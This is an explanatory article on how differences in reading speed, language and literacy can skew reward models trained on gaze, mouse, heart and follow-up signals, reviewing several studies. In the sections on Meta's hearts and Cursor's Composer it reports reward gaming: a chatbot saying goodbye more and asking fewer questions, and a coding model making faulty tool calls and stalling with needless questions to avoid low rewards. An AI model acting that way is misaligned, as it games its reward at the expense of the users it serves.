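# How differences between readers can skew reward models trained on reading behaviour

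## Implicit feedback, reward models and the reading eye

A reward model is a program, usually a language model, that scores an answer to predict how much people would prefer it. Chatbot developers use these scores to train their systems to give answers that people like. Most reward models learn from explicit feedback, which means judgements that people give on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Researchers have begun to train them on implicit feedback as well. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system records in passing and treats as evidence of preference, such as where a reader's eyes or mouse go, how long the reader stays on an answer, or whether the reader copies a line. An annotator is anyone whose choices or behaviour train a reward model, including users whom nobody asked to rate anything.

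Suppose two people ask a chatbot the same question, get the same answer and like it equally. One reads it in 40 seconds. The other, who learned English at school and speaks another language at home, takes 90. A system that counts reading time as approval records more than twice as much approval from the second reader. If the system instead counts quick reading as approval, the first reader appears to like the answer more. Either way, the data contain a difference of opinion that does not exist, and a reward model trained on them will partly learn reading speed.

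### From choices to a score

The standard way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe how a developer first trains a language model to imitate good answers that people wrote. Writing ideal answers is slow, and for qualities such as tone there is often no single correct answer, so in the next stage annotators have the easier task of picking the better of two answers to the same question. The reward model learns to give the picked answers higher scores. In practice it is a language model whose last layer, which predicts words, is replaced by one that outputs a single number.

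A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that readers will choose A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction because it depends only on the difference, and equal scores give 0.5.

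Training works in the other direction, from choices to scores. An optimiser adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. In the example, the model gave A a probability of 0.73. If the annotator picks A, the optimiser pushes the score difference up with a strength proportional to 1 − 0.73, or 0.27. If the annotator picks B, it pushes the difference down with a strength proportional to 0.73. After many choices over the same pair, the difference settles where the predicted share matches the actual one, which is about 1 if 73 of 100 annotators pick A and about 0.4 if only 60 do.

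The formula has no term for the person who chose. Liu and colleagues call human feedback "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous across annotators", yet a single function r has to fit everyone. Of 100 annotators, a difference of 0.4 may mean that all lean slightly towards A, that 60 firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or that 20 always pick A while the recorded choices of the other 80 are random. The last case is much more plausible when software guesses choices from behaviour, and guesses well for some people and badly for others, than when people sit down to compare two answers.

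Once the reward model is trained, it scores answers written by the language model, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training also applies a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its original version, because reward models are imperfect and training hard against one tends to exploit its flaws.

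Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces r(A) with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of answer A's current probability to its probability when training began. This measures how much more probable the answer has become. Training on each pair then raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one. DPO still requires a label for which answer won, though, and where no person has given one, a reward model can supply it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, predicting preferences from gaze and mouse movements and running DPO on the predictions. A mistaken interpretation of behaviour can therefore reach the language model through DPO too.

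### Why developers want implicit feedback

People rarely press the feedback buttons. Chang and colleagues put the share of users who do at 1 to 3%, a figure they take from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training on users' complaints. *DRIFT* takes it from a 2024 guide on the blog of Nebuly, a software vendor, so neither paper measured the share itself.

Measured rates of explicit feedback are similar to the 1 to 3% figure or lower, depending on the denominator. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google. Their sample covered 372 developers and about 6,300 conversations, with some 36,000 turns in all. The developers left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 turns, which is 0.6% of turns, spread over 2% of conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*,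 Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a heart reaction on roughly 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. These rates don't strictly confirm the 1 to 3% figure, which is a share of users, but they are consistent with it in that explicit feedback covers very little of what people read.

The feedback users do give is probably unrepresentative too. Wang and colleagues note that the users who respond often hold extreme opinions. Asking everyone for ratings more often may make users less satisfied, as earlier work on recommender systems cited by Chang and colleagues suggests.

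Search engines and recommender systems made up for the same shortage by using clicks. Researchers were discussing implicit feedback for recommenders by 1998, and in 2002 Thorsten Joachims described how to improve a search engine using the results that people click. *Feedback beyond accuracy* (van der Sluis and van den Broek, 2022) cites work in which clicks, browsing records and related features raised the precision of search rankings by up to 31%. But users usually end their search at a chatbot's answer, and they seldom follow its links, if it has any.

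So developers look for other signals of preference. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train reward models on clicks, copies and skips. They point out that such data contain no definite negatives, since an answer that nobody copied may still have pleased its reader. Nam and colleagues used the tone of follow-up messages, which gave them a positive or negative signal on about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the thumbs did. Reading time covers far more answers, because every answer that someone reads has one. There is also some evidence that the way people read an answer reflects whether they prefer it. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people and found distinct reading patterns on the answers they preferred and the answers they did not.

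### What the eyes do during reading

A reader's eyes take in text during stops, called fixations, and jump between them in movements called saccades. Fixations typically last 200 to 300 milliseconds, according to Al-Khalifa (2025), in *Eye Movement Patterns as Indicators of Text Complexity in Arabic*. Saccades take 20 to 40 milliseconds and cover seven to nine characters in alphabetic scripts, and the reader is practically blind during them. Saccades that return to text the eye has already passed are called regressions, and van der Sluis and van den Broek put them at about 10% of all saccades in skilled readers. Readers also skip words, mostly short and predictable ones. In *The PSR corpus*, a collection of eye movements on Persian sentences, readers skipped about 23% of the words on the first pass, and regressions made up about 15% of the data.

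*The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, a methods guide, describes several measures that researchers build from these events. First fixation duration is the length of the first stop on a word. Gaze duration adds up all the stops on the word before the eye first leaves it, and total fixation time includes later returns. The sum of total fixation time over a whole text, plus the time spent in saccades, is close to reading time, the total time a reader spends on the text. Reading time is the only one of these measures that doesn't need an eye tracker. A web page can estimate it from when an answer appears and when the reader moves on.

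These numbers can account for the two readers' times of 40 and 90 seconds without any difference in how much they like the answer. If the answer has 200 words and each fixation, together with the saccade after it, takes 0.28 seconds, the first reader makes about 140 fixations, or 0.7 per word. The second makes about 320, or 1.6 per word, by skipping fewer words, stopping more than once on long words and going back more often. In practice, slower readers also tend to make longer fixations.

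Psychologists mostly treat eye movements as a trace of mental work. In 1980 Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed what is now called the eye-mind link, the idea that the eye stays on a word for as long as the mind is processing it. *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* gives the working rule that follows, which is that readers fixate longer on a difficult word and make more saccades back to earlier words. The evidence is strong for single words. van der Sluis and van den Broek report that a word's frequency accounts for as much as 30 to 90 milliseconds of the time spent on it, and that readers who settle on the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word go back. The link is weaker for the understanding of whole passages. It shows mainly when something goes wrong, such as when two sentences contradict each other, and good readers of well-written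 text seldom encounter that. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, a meta-analysis, also found more skipping and fewer fixations when attention had drifted, so a reader who moves quickly and smoothly through an answer may have found it easy or may not have been paying attention.

A reward model must instead infer the reader's opinion from their eye movements. Van der Sluis and van den Broek call this the "like more, look more" assumption, and Chang and colleagues choose their features partly on the grounds that users spend more time on an answer they like. The assumption has some support, but it is hard to reconcile with the eye-mind link, under which longer reading time is a sign of effort. It also doesn't hold at every scale. People spend longer on interesting sentences, but interest tends to shorten the time they spend on a text as a whole.

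Eye movements also depend on who is reading. *EMTeC* (Bolliger, Haller and colleagues, 2025), a study of 107 native English speakers reading texts by language models, reviews earlier findings that a person's eye-movement habits stay so similar from task to task that software can recognise the person by them. Researchers have also used eye movements to detect dyslexia and to estimate how well someone knows a language. For a reward model, this means that facts about the reader are mixed into what is supposed to be evidence about the answer.

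### From different reading to unequal influence

Differences in reading speed can give some readers' preferences more weight than others', depending on how a system uses reading time. Suppose a slower reader spends 90 seconds on a good answer and 60 on a poor one, while a faster reader spends 40 and 27. Both spend about 50% longer on the good answer, so a system that compares each person only with their own habits would draw the same conclusion from both. A system that uses raw seconds gets gaps of 30 and 13, and gives the slower reader's preference more than twice the weight.

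The problem is worse if reading time means something different for the two readers. The slower reader may spend longest on the poor answer because its sentences are tangled. Extra time then signals dislike, and rescaling the times cannot fix a rule that treats it as approval. The harm also depends on whether the groups want different things. A reward model that draws mostly on one group still ranks the answers correctly for the rest if everyone prefers the same answer, but not where their preferences differ, for instance if second-language readers want plainer wording than first-language readers do.

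Eye-tracking researchers have measured for decades how reading changes with language, skill and age, so this part of the argument is well supported. The claim that these differences skew reward models is mostly inference. Experiments show that reading behaviour can train a reward model, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no published study that reports a reward model's accuracy separately for groups of readers, such as second-language readers or readers with dyslexia. Chang and colleagues give accuracies for all their annotators together. *PEBS* (2026) also gives an overall accuracy for its base reward model, which was trained on explicit choices. That model was 64% accurate on people whose data it had not seen. The study does not break this figure down by group, although the participants came from 75 countries and the dataset covers 24 demographic attributes.

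The closest studies compare something other than how people read. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found reward models less accurate on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English, by 0.04 on average, but it varied the dialect of the text and not the reader. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found statistically significant gaps between demographic groups' average scores in all eight of the leading reward models it tested. However, a model can give two groups different average scores and still predict both groups' preferences well. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examines whose opinions reward models match. Deaf and autistic people appear in one of its tests, but as the people the questions are about. *MixDPO* (2026) comes closer because it breaks down its results by annotators' demographic subgroup, but it uses labels that they gave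 deliberately.

An overall figure can hide differences between groups, as *AltRA-Test* (2026) found with language models that judge in place of human annotators. Four models passed a test of agreement with annotators drawn from the whole pool, but only one passed when the test was applied within each of 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Two of the others failed only in the Latinx group. The misses were small, so the result is more a warning about relying on overall figures than proof of a large injustice.

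The best parallel for gaze comes from language testing. *Language Proficiency Assessment from Eye Movements in Naturalistic Passage Reading* (2026) scores readers' English from their eye movements and checks whether the score is biased by how close a reader's first language is to English. In one of its two datasets, with everyone reading the same texts, the bias was statistically significant for all six sets of eye-movement features. The score estimates proficiency, not preference, and nobody has yet run the same check on a reward model.

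## How gaze, mouse movements and reactions become a reward

A reward model can use behaviour as part of its input or as the label it learns to predict. In the first design, the model receives a record of how someone read two answers and predicts which one that person preferred. It applies one interpretation of reading behaviour to everyone, which is a problem when readers differ. In the second design, the model receives only text and predicts how people will react to it, so the people who react most often have the most influence on what it learns.

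### Webcam gaze and mouse movements

Chang and colleagues used behaviour as input. To build their dataset, IFLLM, they had crowdworkers pick a topic and ask chatbots at least three questions about it. In the comparison tasks, workers saw answers from two language models side by side and marked the better one before asking the next question. Software called WebGazer used each worker's own webcam to estimate where on the screen they were looking. About every 0.1 seconds, the website logged the gaze and mouse positions, along with the character of text at each position.

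From this log the researchers computed a list of numbers, or features, for each answer. One is the time the reader's gaze spent on the answer, leaving out periods when the reader was probably typing or filling in the form. Webcam gaze estimates jump about, so the software counts a reader as still on an answer for one second after each gaze point that lands there. Other features are the furthest character the reader reached and the average reading position in each of 20 equal slices of time. The researchers computed nearly the same features from the mouse movements.

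Some features compare the time spent on each of the two answers, as a difference or a ratio. Differences in seconds give slower readers more weight, while ratios largely cancel out reading speed. Chang and colleagues included both kinds.

Their reward model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree runs a short series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether the reader spent more than 20 seconds on the left answer, and the trees vote for left or right. The labels are the workers' choices. The researchers trained the forest on four fifths of 695 answer pairs, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every pair had been used for testing.

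The forest predicted 64% of choices correctly. Reward models that used only the text reached about 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the pairs without training on them, reached 53%. Both are close to guessing, probably because the chatbots rarely made errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice. The forest's accuracy fell to 63% without gaze data and to 61% without mouse data. The mouse data was useful partly because of the page layout. Long answers overflowed their boxes, so readers had to keep the mouse over an answer to scroll it. On short answers the mouse could rest anywhere, and the forest relied more on gaze.

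The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs they later tested on, which tends to inflate accuracy. A forest with every feature was 61% accurate, so the gain that doesn't depend on this selection is about 5 percentage points. The method also works much better for comparisons than for ratings. Behaviour and text together explained only about 5% of the variation in the scores from 1 to 5 that workers gave single answers. The researchers suggest that some workers score more generously than others. A choice between two answers avoids that problem because the same person judges both.

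### Why better predictions did not mean better training

Chang and colleagues then used each reward model's predictions as labels for DPO on eight small language models. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared the scores with those of the same models before DPO.

| Source of the preference labels | Accuracy on workers' choices | Average gain in score after DPO |
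|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own choices | 100% by definition | 0.11 |

Adding gaze raised accuracy slightly but nearly halved the training gain. The paper's two main results, 64% accuracy and a nearly tripled training gain, therefore come from different reward models.

Chang and colleagues think that the forest overfitted the gaze data, learning accidents of the recordings along with real patterns. The results by answer length fit this explanation. On short answers, the two forests led to almost equal gains, 0.20 with gaze and 0.22 without. On long answers, the gains were 0.23 with gaze and 0.43 without.

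Gaze may not have helped prediction in the first place. The difference in accuracy is about 10 of the 695 pairs, which could easily be chance. The evidence that gaze hurt training is somewhat better, because the difference in training gain is about twice its standard error, but it isn't strong either.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how useful labels are for training. It counts every pair equally, whereas the version of DPO used here gives more weight to pairs on which the reward model is confident. With gaze data, a forest could label a few more close pairs correctly but make some confident mistakes on long answers, so that its accuracy improved while its labels became worse for training. The researchers did not test this directly.

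The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where the workers' own choices, which are correct by definition, helped less than predictions that were wrong more than a third of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the choices came without confidence levels, so the researchers had to use a simpler form of DPO. But it is plausible that the predictions helped more because a model trained on many people's choices smooths out the odd choices of any one person. This smoothing helps if an odd choice was a slip, but it removes a real preference if the reader wanted something different.

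In a small check with human raters, answers improved after training with the gaze-and-mouse forest but not after training with the text-only model. The check covered only 30 questions and one language model, and it left out the mouse-only forest, which had done best. A reward model that needs behaviour as input also cannot score an answer until someone has read it, so each new round of training requires new readers.

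### Eye trackers in the laboratory

A dedicated eye tracker avoids much of the webcam's noise. *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one to record students as they read pairs of chatbot answers. The answers averaged 65 words and fitted on one screen, so nobody had to scroll. After each pair, the students rated their preference on a five-point scale. The dataset, GREAT, has 487 usable readings of answer pairs.

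The reward model combines text and gaze. A frozen language model, Llama 7B, turns each answer into a list of numbers. The researchers add a measure of how predictable the wording is and up to three eye measures: total fixation time, number of regressions, and average gaze time per pixel. A gating layer learns how much weight to give the eye measures, and a small network outputs a score. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula on the students' own preferences.

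When students had a strong preference, as in about 30% of the data, text alone predicted it with 60.1% accuracy. Adding the best pair of eye measures raised accuracy to 63.9%, and adding all three raised it to 63.7%. Both gains were barely statistically significant, and the other two combinations He and colleagues tried did not reach significance. With roughly 150 strong preferences, a gain of 3.8 points means about six more correct predictions. The gains were smaller still when the researchers included weak preferences and ties. Eye movements therefore seem to add a little information to the text, though less than one might hope from better equipment. In a separate statistical analysis, two of the time measures were related to preference in opposite directions.

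Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not train a reward model on their eye-tracking dataset, OASST-ETC, but their results show that the choice of measure matters a lot. Readers saw two answers one after the other. On the rejected answers, they spent more time per word, made more fixations per word and had longer first fixations, with differences of about 0.2 standard deviations. If these differences follow a bell curve, always picking the answer with less time per word would be right about 58% of the time.

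That rule is the reverse of the pattern in IFLLM, where readers spent more time on answers they liked. Both findings can be true because the chosen answers in OASST-ETC were clearly longer than the rejected ones, so a reader could spend more time on a chosen answer overall but less time on each word. Two developers could train on opposite signals from the same recording if one measured seconds per answer and the other measured seconds per word.

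A further complication is that the "chosen" answer was not necessarily the one the reader preferred. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues asked their readers which answer they preferred, but for this analysis they used the labels that came with the original dataset, so the result links one group's eye movements to another group's preferences. The statistical analysis by He and colleagues also used the original labels, though their reward model did not. Their students agreed with those labels about 80% of the time. With borrowed labels, it is impossible to tell whether a reader lingered on an answer because of its quality or because that reader's taste differed from the labellers'.

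### Predicted gaze

Eye trackers are expensive and impractical to use with millions of people. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) instead uses synthetic gaze, eye-movement measures that a model predicts from the text alone. Its system, GazeReward, uses two models to predict these measures. One estimates the total reading time for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The other also estimates first fixation duration, the number of fixations, the share of readers who would look at the word, and the time before the eye moves on to the right.

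A small network converts these estimates into embeddings, lists of numbers in the same format that the reward model uses for words. The researchers then combine the two in one of two ways:

- GazeConcat places the gaze embeddings in front of the text, between two special markers, so the reward model receives a longer input.
- GazeAdd adds each gaze embedding to the embedding of the matching token, so the input keeps its length.

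The rest is a standard reward model, built on Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B and trained with the Bradley–Terry formula. On the OASST1 dataset, the best gaze version raised accuracy from 65.5% to 71.5% with Llama and from 66.3% to 71.0% with Mistral. On HelpSteer2, another dataset of rated answers, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 62.4% with Llama and from 54.1% to 58.7% with Mistral. The paper lists relative gains, so the rise from 53.3% to 62.4% appears as 17%, although it is about 9 percentage points. The largest gain it lists, 46.9% on the RewardBench test, is for a Mistral reward model whose accuracy rose from 41.2%, which is worse than chance, to 60.5%.

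These gains are larger than those from real gaze in GREAT, which is odd because synthetic gaze contains no information about any actual reader, and the reward model already has the text that the predictor uses. The predictors may have learned something useful about language from recordings of people reading, such as which words are hard, and supply it in a form the reward model can easily use. The extra trained layers may also help by themselves. The main comparison is with the same reward model without gaze, so it cannot separate these two explanations.

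OASST-ETC gives some reason to doubt that synthetic gaze works because it captures how people read the answers they like. The researchers ran one of the same predictors on their answers and found weaker differences between chosen and rejected answers than in the human recordings. Where all the readers had agreed, no difference was statistically significant. Averages for a whole answer may, however, miss patterns across individual words, which GazeReward can use. GazeReward also did not train a language model with its more accurate scores, so it does not show whether they produce a better chatbot.

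### Gaze inside the training formula

Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, do without a reward model and put gaze directly into DPO. The quantity that DPO tries to make small during training is called the loss, and they add a second term to it:

L = L(DPO) + α · cos(h₁, h₀) · ‖g₁ − g₀‖

Here h₁ and h₀ are the language model's internal representations of the better and the worse text, and cos measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. The vectors g₁ and g₀ describe how people read each text, for example the number of fixations and regressions, and ‖g₁ − g₀‖ is the distance between the two vectors. The constant α sets the term's weight.

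Suppose the model represents two texts almost identically, with a similarity of 0.9. If people read them very differently, at a distance of 2, the term is 1.8α. If people read them in much the same way, at a distance of 0.5, the term is only 0.45α. Training therefore pushes hardest to separate texts that the model represents similarly but people read differently. Because a distance is never negative, it can't show which text is better. The ordinary label determines that, and gaze only adjusts how much the difference matters.

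Bondar and colleagues tested the method on grammar rather than chatbot answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 153 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, then asked it to judge new sentences. Ordinary DPO on so little data lowered the model's accuracy from 76.6% to 72.6%. With gaze data, accuracy reached 80.2%. On types of sentence unlike those in training, accuracy was 72.9% for the original model, 67.2% after ordinary DPO and 79.3% with gaze data.

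Only about half of the improvement over ordinary DPO came from gaze. When the researchers removed the gaze distance from the new term but kept the similarity part, accuracy was 76.2% on familiar types of sentence and 73.7% on unfamiliar ones. Adding synthetic gaze for 30 more pairs did not help, although that version lacked duration data.

The method also mixes differences between readers into the training signal. Each participant saw only one sentence of a pair, so g₁ and g₀ always come from different people. If one reads slowly and the other quickly, the distance is large even when the sentences are equally easy. Averaging over readers first would cancel much of this effect, but when Bondar and colleagues tried it, accuracy on unfamiliar sentences fell slightly, from 79.3% to 78.2%. The variation between readers may carry some information, but it is equally possible that 20 varied examples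 per pair made it harder for the model to memorise the data.

### Hearts as labels

None of these systems has run in a public chatbot. Deployed products use signals that need no camera, mostly as labels. Han and colleagues, at Meta, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a message from the Meta AI chatbot. They call the hearts implicit feedback, but users give them on purpose, so they are closer to explicit feedback. A heart is still an imprecise judgement of the message, since people often send one to end a conversation warmly.

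The researchers chose hearts over other signals because hearts were associated with users returning. A person whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The reward model, P[Love], is a Llama 3 8B model that takes up to ten turns of conversation and outputs the probability of a heart. The researchers trained it on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% because hearts are so rare in practice.

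Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, which raises the problem that Wang, Yang and colleagues point out for copies. People also differ in their propensity to react, meaning how likely they are to produce a recordable action given what they think of the answer. Satisfied users who seldom send hearts therefore look dissatisfied in the data.

P[Love] predicted averages well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. But the correlation could be just as high if most hearts came from one kind of user.

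Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards at once: helpfulness (weighted 0.7), safety (0.3) and hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a hearts weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%, from 0.1% to 0.128% of messages.

The side effects were easier to notice:

- The helpfulness score fell by about 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger.
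- The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%. In the training data, such messages had been twice as likely as others to get a heart.
- Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.
- P[Love] gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot turns them down.

With the larger weight, the chatbot sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who had only typed something unclear. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Training on hearts thus moved the chatbot towards the people and occasions that produce them. The same would happen if the users who react differed from the rest in age or first language, although the researchers did not examine that.

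### Follow-up messages as labels

A user's follow-up message is a richer signal than a heart reaction. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages by how satisfied they sounded. In a sample of 10,000, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive.

To find more positive examples, the researchers also counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement. They relabelled some neutral messages as positive when a similar message at most two turns away was positive, then dropped the remaining neutral ones. This left 186,000 examples at four levels, from outright rejection (1) to clear satisfaction (4).

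The reward model learns to estimate the probabilities that a user's reaction to an answer will be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The answer's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 give a score of 2.7. Unlike IFLLM's forest, the model doesn't need a reader after training, so it can score any number of new answers.

The larger version of WildReward was 69.7% accurate on the hardest part of the RM-Bench test, where the best of eight conventional reward models reached 62.8%. But it scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below seven of the eight, and 62.5% on a test of ordinary human preferences, where the best scored 64.6%. Peng and colleagues also used its scores to train a language model with DPO on answers the model wrote during training. This raised the language model's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while a conventional reward model raised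 it to 60.4.

Users often reply angrily when a chatbot rightly refuses a request. The researchers found and corrected 572 cases where such a reaction had been misread, about 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, the smaller version of the reward model became much worse at recognising a proper refusal, with accuracy falling from 90.4% to 28.5%. If one group of readers is much less common in the data than others, errors in reading its behaviour could similarly distort what the model learns, even if they hardly change the overall accuracy.

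Peng and colleagues also compared datasets of equal size from different numbers of users. Reward models trained on data from ten times as many users were consistently more accurate. This supports collecting data from many users, although the test measured only overall accuracy.

### What companies say they train on

Apart from Meta's hearts, the clearest public account comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how they use these decisions directly as a reward, without a separate reward model. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion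 is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size. The system handles over 400 million requests a day, and a new version can go out and bring back data within two hours. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

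Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes collecting users' responses to the live product and combining them into rewards. According to a summary on daily.dev, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also found ways to avoid low rewards, by making faulty tool calls and by asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits.

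GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new model for the Copilot assistant had a 12% higher acceptance rate, and that programmers accepted and kept 20% more characters from it. Both figures measure how well the product works, and a company can use them for this purpose without training on them.

Whether a suggestion is recorded as accepted can depend on how fast the programmer reads. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, which describes RLinf's open reconstruction of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within 10 seconds. Suppose a programmer would accept 40% of suggestions. With Cursor's example rewards, the expected reward is 0.15, so the tool should show them. If the programmer reads slowly and needs more than 10 seconds for half of the ones they would accept, the recorded rate is 20% and the expected reward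 is −0.05. A tool trained on this person alone would learn to show nothing, although the person would still accept 40% of the suggestions given enough time. Cursor has not said that it applies such a time limit.

The table below lists the main signals, what developers take them to mean, and the reader trait that seems most likely to distort each one. The traits are inferred from how each signal works and from research on reading. None of these studies tested them.

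| Signal | Assumed meaning | Reader trait most likely to disturb it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on an answer | The reader likes it | Slow reading, as in L2 reading or dyslexia |
| Time or fixations per word | The answer is hard to read or poor | L2 reading or low literacy |
| Regressions | The reader is engaged | Dyslexia |
| Furthest character reached | The reader liked the answer enough to finish it | Difficulty sustaining attention, as in ADHD |
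| Mouse position | The mouse follows the eye | Limited hand control, more common in old age |
| Synthetic gaze | The effort a typical reader would make | Any trait that was rare among the people whose reading trained the predictor |
| Heart reaction | The reader is pleased | Age, through habits of using emoji |
| Follow-up message | A complaint means a bad answer, and a related question means a good one | Limited ability to write in the language of the chat |
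| Accepting a suggestion within a time limit | The suggestion is useful | Slow reading |

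## Reading in a first or second language, in different scripts and with different levels of literacy

Readers differ in how fast they read any text, easy or hard, and in how much features such as rare words slow them down. Comparing each person only with their own average removes differences in baseline speed, but readers who are slowed more by rare words will still linger on different answers from those who are slowed less.

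### How fast adults read

Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute. This is the average of 190 studies from 1901 to 2019, most of them on English, with 18,573 participants. It is well below the 300 words a minute that eye-movement researchers have often quoted. Most adults without reading problems read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so a 200-word chatbot answer can take one normal first-language reader 40 seconds and another 69.

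The text matters too. Fiction goes faster, at about 260 words a minute, and its shorter words account for most of the difference. A rough formula for English is

expected rate = 238 × 4.6 / average word length in letters

For an answer whose words average 5.1 letters, this gives a reading speed of 215 words a minute, so the average reader takes about 5 seconds longer to read 200 words.

A person's reading speed is fairly stable. When people read two texts of 7,300 words each, their speeds had a correlation of 0.95. On short tests, the correlation is closer to 0.7. A slow reader therefore stays slow from one answer to the next. Collecting more data from that person improves the estimate of their baseline but does not average out the difference between them and other readers.

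Almost all of these figures come from people who knew they were being timed. In a study of 298 undergraduates, those who read a psychology chapter in the laboratory took 34 minutes and those who read it at home took 69, but both groups did equally well on a quiz. The comparison is rough because the home readers timed themselves and took the quiz later. Still, ordinary chatbot users' reading times are probably longer and more varied than those measured in laboratories.

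### Reading in a second language

*Eye Movement Patterns in Natural Reading* (Cop, Drieghe and Duyck, 2015) compared first- and second-language reading in the same people, Dutch speakers who read half of a novel in Dutch and the other half in English. In English, they took 20% longer per sentence, made 21% more fixations and skipped slightly fewer words. Their saccades were 12% shorter, but the rate of regressions did not change. Because each person read in both languages, differences in intelligence or motivation between people cannot explain the gap.

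These bilinguals read Dutch much as English monolinguals read English, so being bilingual did not in itself slow them down. For a reward model, whether a user is an "L2 reader" therefore depends on the language they are reading, and the same user's baseline can change when they switch the language of the chat.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Color Cues on Word Segmentation by L2 Chinese Readers*, found a far larger gap. They compared 102 native readers of Chinese with 60 second-language (L2) readers, who had studied the language for six years on average. The L2 readers spent 7,823 milliseconds on a sentence, 2.5 times as long as the native readers' 3,126. Most of the extra time came from additional fixations, about 28 per sentence against 12, but each fixation was also 17% longer. The L2 readers moved forward by about half a character at a time, compared with three and a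 half for the native readers. They still understood the sentences, answering 86% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 92% for the native readers.

Several differences between the studies push in the same direction:

- Dutch and English share an alphabet and many similar words. Most of the L2 readers of Chinese had grown up with an alphabet and had to learn thousands of characters.
- Chinese has no spaces between words, and Li and colleagues chose sentences in which it was briefly unclear where a word ended. Some versions marked word boundaries in colour, but this had little effect on overall reading.
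- A novel builds up a context that helps with the next sentence, whereas the Chinese sentences stood alone.
- The Chinese study compared different people, so the two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to language.

Neither study can show how much each of these contributes, but the script cannot be the whole explanation, because gaps of this size also occur in English. In a study of Japanese university students who had learned English for at least six years, those who answered more than three quarters of the comprehension questions correctly read easy English prose at 139 words a minute, while the others read it at 61. Dutch-speaking students in another experiment were nearly as fast in their second language as in their first, reading at 174 words a minute compared with 189.

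The table converts some of these rates into the time it would take to read a 200-word answer. The comparison is rough because the texts differed.

| Reader of English | Words a minute | Time for 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Quick L1 reader | 300 | 40 seconds |
| Average L1 reader | 238 | 50 seconds |
| L2 reader who takes 20% longer than the average L1 reader | 198 | 61 seconds |
| Slow L1 reader | 175 | 69 seconds |
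| Japanese student with good comprehension | 139 | 86 seconds |
| Japanese student with weaker comprehension | 61 | 197 seconds |

A quick native reader could plausibly take 40 seconds to read 200 words that take a competent learner of the language 90 seconds.

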